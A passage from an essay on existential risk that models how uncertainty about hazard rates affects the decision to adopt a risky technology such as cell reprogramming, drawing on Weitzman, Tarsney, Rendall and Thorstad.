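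For AI, it would help to know whether the same dangerous behaviour returns in each new generation of systems and whether the methods that corrected it still work. Fewer failures would mean little if developers had tested the new systems on easier tasks or given them less freedom. Evidence for a single handover would instead include a demonstrated ability to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system without permission, and some way to check the aims of the people or AI systems that held that power.

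None of these measurements can show directly that a low hazard will stay low. If a hazard of 0.1% a year halved every fifty years for two centuries, it would reach about 0.006% a year. If it then stopped falling, humanity could expect to last another 16,000 years. If it kept halving, humanity would have a 99.5% chance of surviving that danger forever. The two centuries of data would be identical in both cases, so people would need to know why the hazard had fallen to judge which was more likely. If governments had reduced it by dismantling their largest arsenals, progress might stop once few weapons remained, and a later government could rebuild them. A defence that worked against any engineered pathogen and that nobody could easily turn off would be a much better reason to expect lasting safety.

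## How to decide when nobody knows which model is right

A government deciding about cell reprogramming won't know which kind of danger it faces, but it can judge how likely each possibility is. Averaging the possible hazard rates and putting the result into the formulas gives badly wrong answers.

Suppose that the hazard is constant, with an even chance of being 0.1 or 0.0001 per century. Humanity can expect to last 10 centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected future is

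$$\frac{10 + 10{,}000}{2} = 5{,}005 \text{ centuries.}$$

The two rates average 0.05005 per century, which suggests a future of only 20 centuries, even though half of the possible worlds are very safe.

| Centuries from now | Chance of survival when the rate is unknown | Chance of survival at the average rate | Hazard that survivors should expect, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
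| 10 | 68% | 61% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 50% | 8% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The expected hazard in the last column falls even though neither possible hazard changes, because the longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is that the hazard was low all along.

Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a follow-up to his post on space settlement, applies this reasoning to two economists' estimates of extinction risk. At Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year, humanity has almost no chance of surviving 10,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. If we take Ng's estimate as 0.01% a year and consider both equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%.

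The mistake is even larger if later centuries are more valuable. In the 2019 version of Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the hazard rate matters more than any other number and is the hardest to estimate. The rate includes the chance that another civilisation would eventually replace humanity, which would make extinction a smaller loss. Plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

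Tarsney therefore gives results for many possible rates. At 0.1% a year, a project to protect humanity's future does about a thousandth as much good as helping people today. At one in a million a year, it does 158 million times as much. Someone who gives the first rate a 99% chance and the second a 1% chance should value the project at about 1.6 million times the alternative. If they averaged the rates instead, they would value it at about a thousandth of the alternative.

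### The lowest rate in the long run

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the general result for discount rates. Let scenario $j$ have probability $\pi_j$ and a constant rate $r_j$. Something worth 1 at time $t$ is worth $e^{-r_jt}$ today in that scenario, so its expected value today is

$$A(t) = \sum_j \pi_j e^{-r_jt}.$$

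The rate at which $A(t)$ declines is a weighted average of the possible rates:

$$R(t) = -\frac{A'(t)}{A(t)} = \sum_j w_j(t)\,r_j, \qquad w_j(t) = \frac{\pi_j e^{-r_jt}}{A(t)}.$$

A scenario with a high rate loses weight faster than one with a low rate, so in the long run nearly all the weight is on the lowest rate, and $R(t)$ approaches it. Weitzman assumed that the project is small compared with the economy and that its returns don't depend on how the economy fares. Giving up a major technology is not a small project, but the survival calculation doesn't need this assumption, because it adds up the value of each whole future directly.

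The result holds only if the uncertainty persists. The economist Christian Gollier found that Weitzman's conclusion holds if shocks to the return on capital are lasting, but that the discount rate should stay flat if those shocks are uncorrelated over time. The same is true of hazards. If the hazard were redrawn every century, with an even chance of being 0.1 or 0.0001, humanity could expect to last only about 20 centuries, because no society would keep drawing the low rate for long. Averaging the rates is therefore roughly right for a hazard that fluctuates, but not for one that is constant and unknown.

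Economists have argued about whether to average present values, since averaging future values instead makes the highest rate dominate. That dispute doesn't affect the survival calculation, because humanity's overall chance of surviving to a given date is the average of its chances in the different scenarios.

How much the best case matters also depends on how likely it is. Suppose someone considers every extinction risk from 0% to 100% per century equally likely. The chance of surviving $n$ centuries is then

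$$\int_0^1 (1-r)^n\,dr = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Summing these chances over all future centuries gives an infinite expected future. But if nothing can last more than a billion years, the expected future is only about 16 centuries, because this person gives very little credence to very low risks. A 1% chance of no risk would add 100,000 centuries. So uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee a long expected future.

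### How likely a one-time danger has to be

Let $q$ be the probability that the danger from cell reprogramming is one-time, with a risk of $p$. Otherwise it is a standing hazard of $h$, and the introduction itself is safe. The value of using the technology is then

$$V_{\text{use}} = ku\left[\frac{q(1-p)}{b} + \frac{1-q}{b+h}\right].$$

Setting this equal to $u/b$, the value of forgoing it, and solving for $q$ gives the break-even probability:

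$$q^* = \frac{\dfrac{1}{k} - \dfrac{b}{b+h}}{(1-p) - \dfrac{b}{b+h}}.$$

For $k = 10$, $p = 10\%$, $h = 0.1$ and $b = 1/8{,}700$, this is about 11%. A society could be 89% sure that the technology will end humanity within about ten centuries and still do better in expectation by using it. If the society instead averaged the two kinds of danger, it would refuse the technology unless it was about 99% sure that the danger was one-time.

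The size of the standing hazard hardly matters once it is far above $b$. A tenfold higher hazard, of 1 per century, raises $q^*$ only from 11.0% to 11.1%, because a hazard of 0.1 already destroys nearly all of the future. The formula is then close to

$$q^* \approx \frac{1}{k(1-p)},$$

so the result depends mainly on the size of the gain.

| Gain from the technology | $q^*$ if the one-time risk is 10% | $q^*$ if the one-time risk is 50% |
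|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 93% | never worth using |
| 2 times | 55% | 100% |
| 10 times | 11% | 20% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Society needs to be much more confident if the technology only makes people richer than if it brings tenfold gains, for which a fairly low $q$ is enough. With Jones's bounded utility and $\gamma = 2$, which caps $k$ at 7/6, $q^*$ is at least 95%. Evidence about how dangers change over time should determine $q$, but whether that $q$ is high enough depends on $k$.

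### The best case for forgoing

The background hazard is uncertain too, so forgoing also has a best case. Suppose society is 90% sure that other dangers add up to 0.1 per century and gives a 10% chance to a world with only natural hazards. Forgoing is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8{,}700 = 879 \text{ centuries,}$$

of which 870 come from the unlikely safe world.

If the background hazard were certainly 0.1, using cell reprogramming would be better whichever kind of danger it posed. But if there is a 10% chance that the world is otherwise safe, and this chance is independent of the kind of danger the technology poses, $q^*$ is 10.5%, almost the same as in a world that is certainly safe. A society that is fairly sure it already faces a background hazard therefore can't ignore the possibility that it would have been safe without the technology.

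When the best cases are very long, they decide the comparison almost by themselves. Let $s_{\text{use}}$ and $s_{\text{forgo}}$ be the chances of reaching lasting safety with and without the technology. If the safe futures last equally long, using it is better when

$$k\,s_{\text{use}} > s_{\text{forgo}}.$$

If the technology brings a tenfold gain, a 5% chance of safety with it is better than a 30% chance without it, but a 2% chance is not.

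### Whether any real chance of safety is enough

Rendall believes uncertainty defeats Thorstad's argument. He suggests there is a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals, or the settlement of space. He adds that some suspected dangers, such as superintelligent AI, may be impossible.

A reader asked why Rendall chose 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%. He replied that it was a subjective judgement, but that he felt confident 0.5% was too low. Beckstead had similarly argued that it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years.

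Sittler doubts that intuitions about overconfidence can settle this. If the supply of dangerous inventions never runs out, even an independent risk of one in a million per century makes surviving a billion years practically impossible. But if only a few causes produce most of the risk, a society that survives a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them. Humanity might also reach "technological maturity", having survived every possible major invention. Getting there could still be very hard, because 500 inventions with a 1% risk each would leave less than a 1% chance of surviving them all.

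Sittler doesn't show that the supply is endless, though. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is endless still has to consider the 10% chance that it runs out, which probably accounts for most of the expected centuries.

In an online discussion of his work, Thorstad conceded that on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would give reducing existential risk astronomical value. But he thought such a sharp, permanent fall in risk is unusual enough that we need positive arguments before giving it even that much credence. On the rival view, risk was low for most of human history, rose recently and will now stay high. That pattern is unusual too, so asking which one seems more natural doesn't settle much.

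Thorstad's stronger point is that the fall in risk must be permanent, since even occasional returns to high risk rule out a very long future. Most of the ways risk might fall could be temporary, so they shouldn't count toward the 5% or 10%.

The dispute is mainly about whether reducing existential risk is worth the sacrifice, and a small chance of a vast future can easily outweigh a modest sacrifice today. Forgoing a technology is different because the future without it might also be vast. Even if we use Rendall's 10% as the value of $q$ for cell reprogramming, it falls just short of the 11% that a tenfold gain requires. Some chance of lasting safety is a good answer to someone who says the future is worthless, but it isn't enough to justify using a technology that might destroy that future.

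### Small probabilities of enormous value

A large enough gain makes the required chance tiny. With the same one-time risk of 10% and standing hazard of 0.1, the break-even $q$ is about 1 in 285,000 for the earlier technology that makes each century a million times as good after a million years. Expected value favours this technology even if society is 99.999% sure that it will destroy humanity within a few thousand years and bring no benefit before then.

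Many people would see this as a reason to distrust expected value. In a talk on his paper, Tarsney raised the same worry about longtermism, because the case for it may depend heavily on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. One remedy is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. Under that rule, society would forgo this technology.

The usual objection to such thresholds is that they conflict with comparisons that seem obvious. Suppose someone can repeatedly exchange a prize for one ten times as valuable, and each exchange reduces the chance of winning by only 1% of its current level. Each exchange looks sensible. But someone who starts with a guaranteed prize and accepts 1,250 exchanges ends up with about a 1 in 285,000 chance of winning anything. Anyone who would refuse that final gamble must either reject one of the exchanges or deny that a series of improvements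 leaves a person better off.

This reply makes thresholds harder to defend, but it doesn't make the final gamble attractive. A better answer for the present decision is to count small possibilities on both sides. If a society that forgoes the technology has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the same gain safely and just as soon by other means, the break-even $q$ rises from 1 in 285,000 to about 1 in 900. If the chance is 10%, it rises to 11%. The case for the extreme gamble therefore depends on near certainty that there is no other route to the gain. The objection still holds where that certainty is justified, but it is weak against a decision based on a probability of 11%.

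### Trying a technology and giving it up

So far we have assumed that the decision is permanent. If society can learn more and change its mind, a technology that isn't worth adopting permanently may still be worth trying. If society discovers that the technology poses a standing hazard, it can avoid most of the danger by withdrawing it. Withdrawal can't do this for a one-time risk, because trying the technology already exposes society to the full risk.

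Survival alone would never give society a reason to withdraw, because each safe year only makes a high hazard look less likely. A trial is informative only if a dangerous technology produces warning signs, such as laboratory accidents or small outbreaks, before it causes a catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger from cell reprogramming is one-time, and the other numbers stay the same. Since 5% is below 11%, society should forgo the technology if its choice is permanent. Now suppose that a century of use would reveal which kind of danger it is, and that society could then withdraw the technology completely. If the danger is standing, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the trial and returning to the safety it had before.

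| Policy | Expected value, in centuries without the technology |
|---|---|
| Use it permanently | 4,010 |
| Forgo it permanently | 8,700 |
| Use it for a century and withdraw it if the hazard is standing | 11,400 |
| Wait a century, learn which danger it poses, then decide | 12,180 |

The option to withdraw reverses the conclusion. It lowers the break-even $q$ from 11% to about 1.2%, or to about 0.12% if the warnings came within ten years.

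This depends on withdrawal being nearly complete. If a hundredth of the hazard remained, the trial would be worth only about 4,700 centuries, and society should again forgo the technology. Knowledge that remains after the laboratories close could easily leave that much danger. Even if withdrawal could remove the whole hazard, the trial would be worthwhile only if society had at least a 63% chance of both recognising the danger and acting on it. After a century of much better lives, people might find reasons to doubt the warnings.

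Waiting is better still if society can learn which danger the technology poses without using it, for example by testing defences against ordinary pathogens. Waiting exposes nobody to the new danger, and society can still choose a trial later. In this example, delaying the trial by a century loses only about a third of the value of an ordinary century. The delay is worthwhile if research has more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of revealing which danger the technology poses.

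The loss is this small only because the background hazard is so small and the example assumes that the ban holds. If the ban failed and the technology came into permanent use, society would end up with the worst policy in the table. Even if research were certain to succeed, waiting would be better than an immediate trial only if the chance of this were below about 10%.
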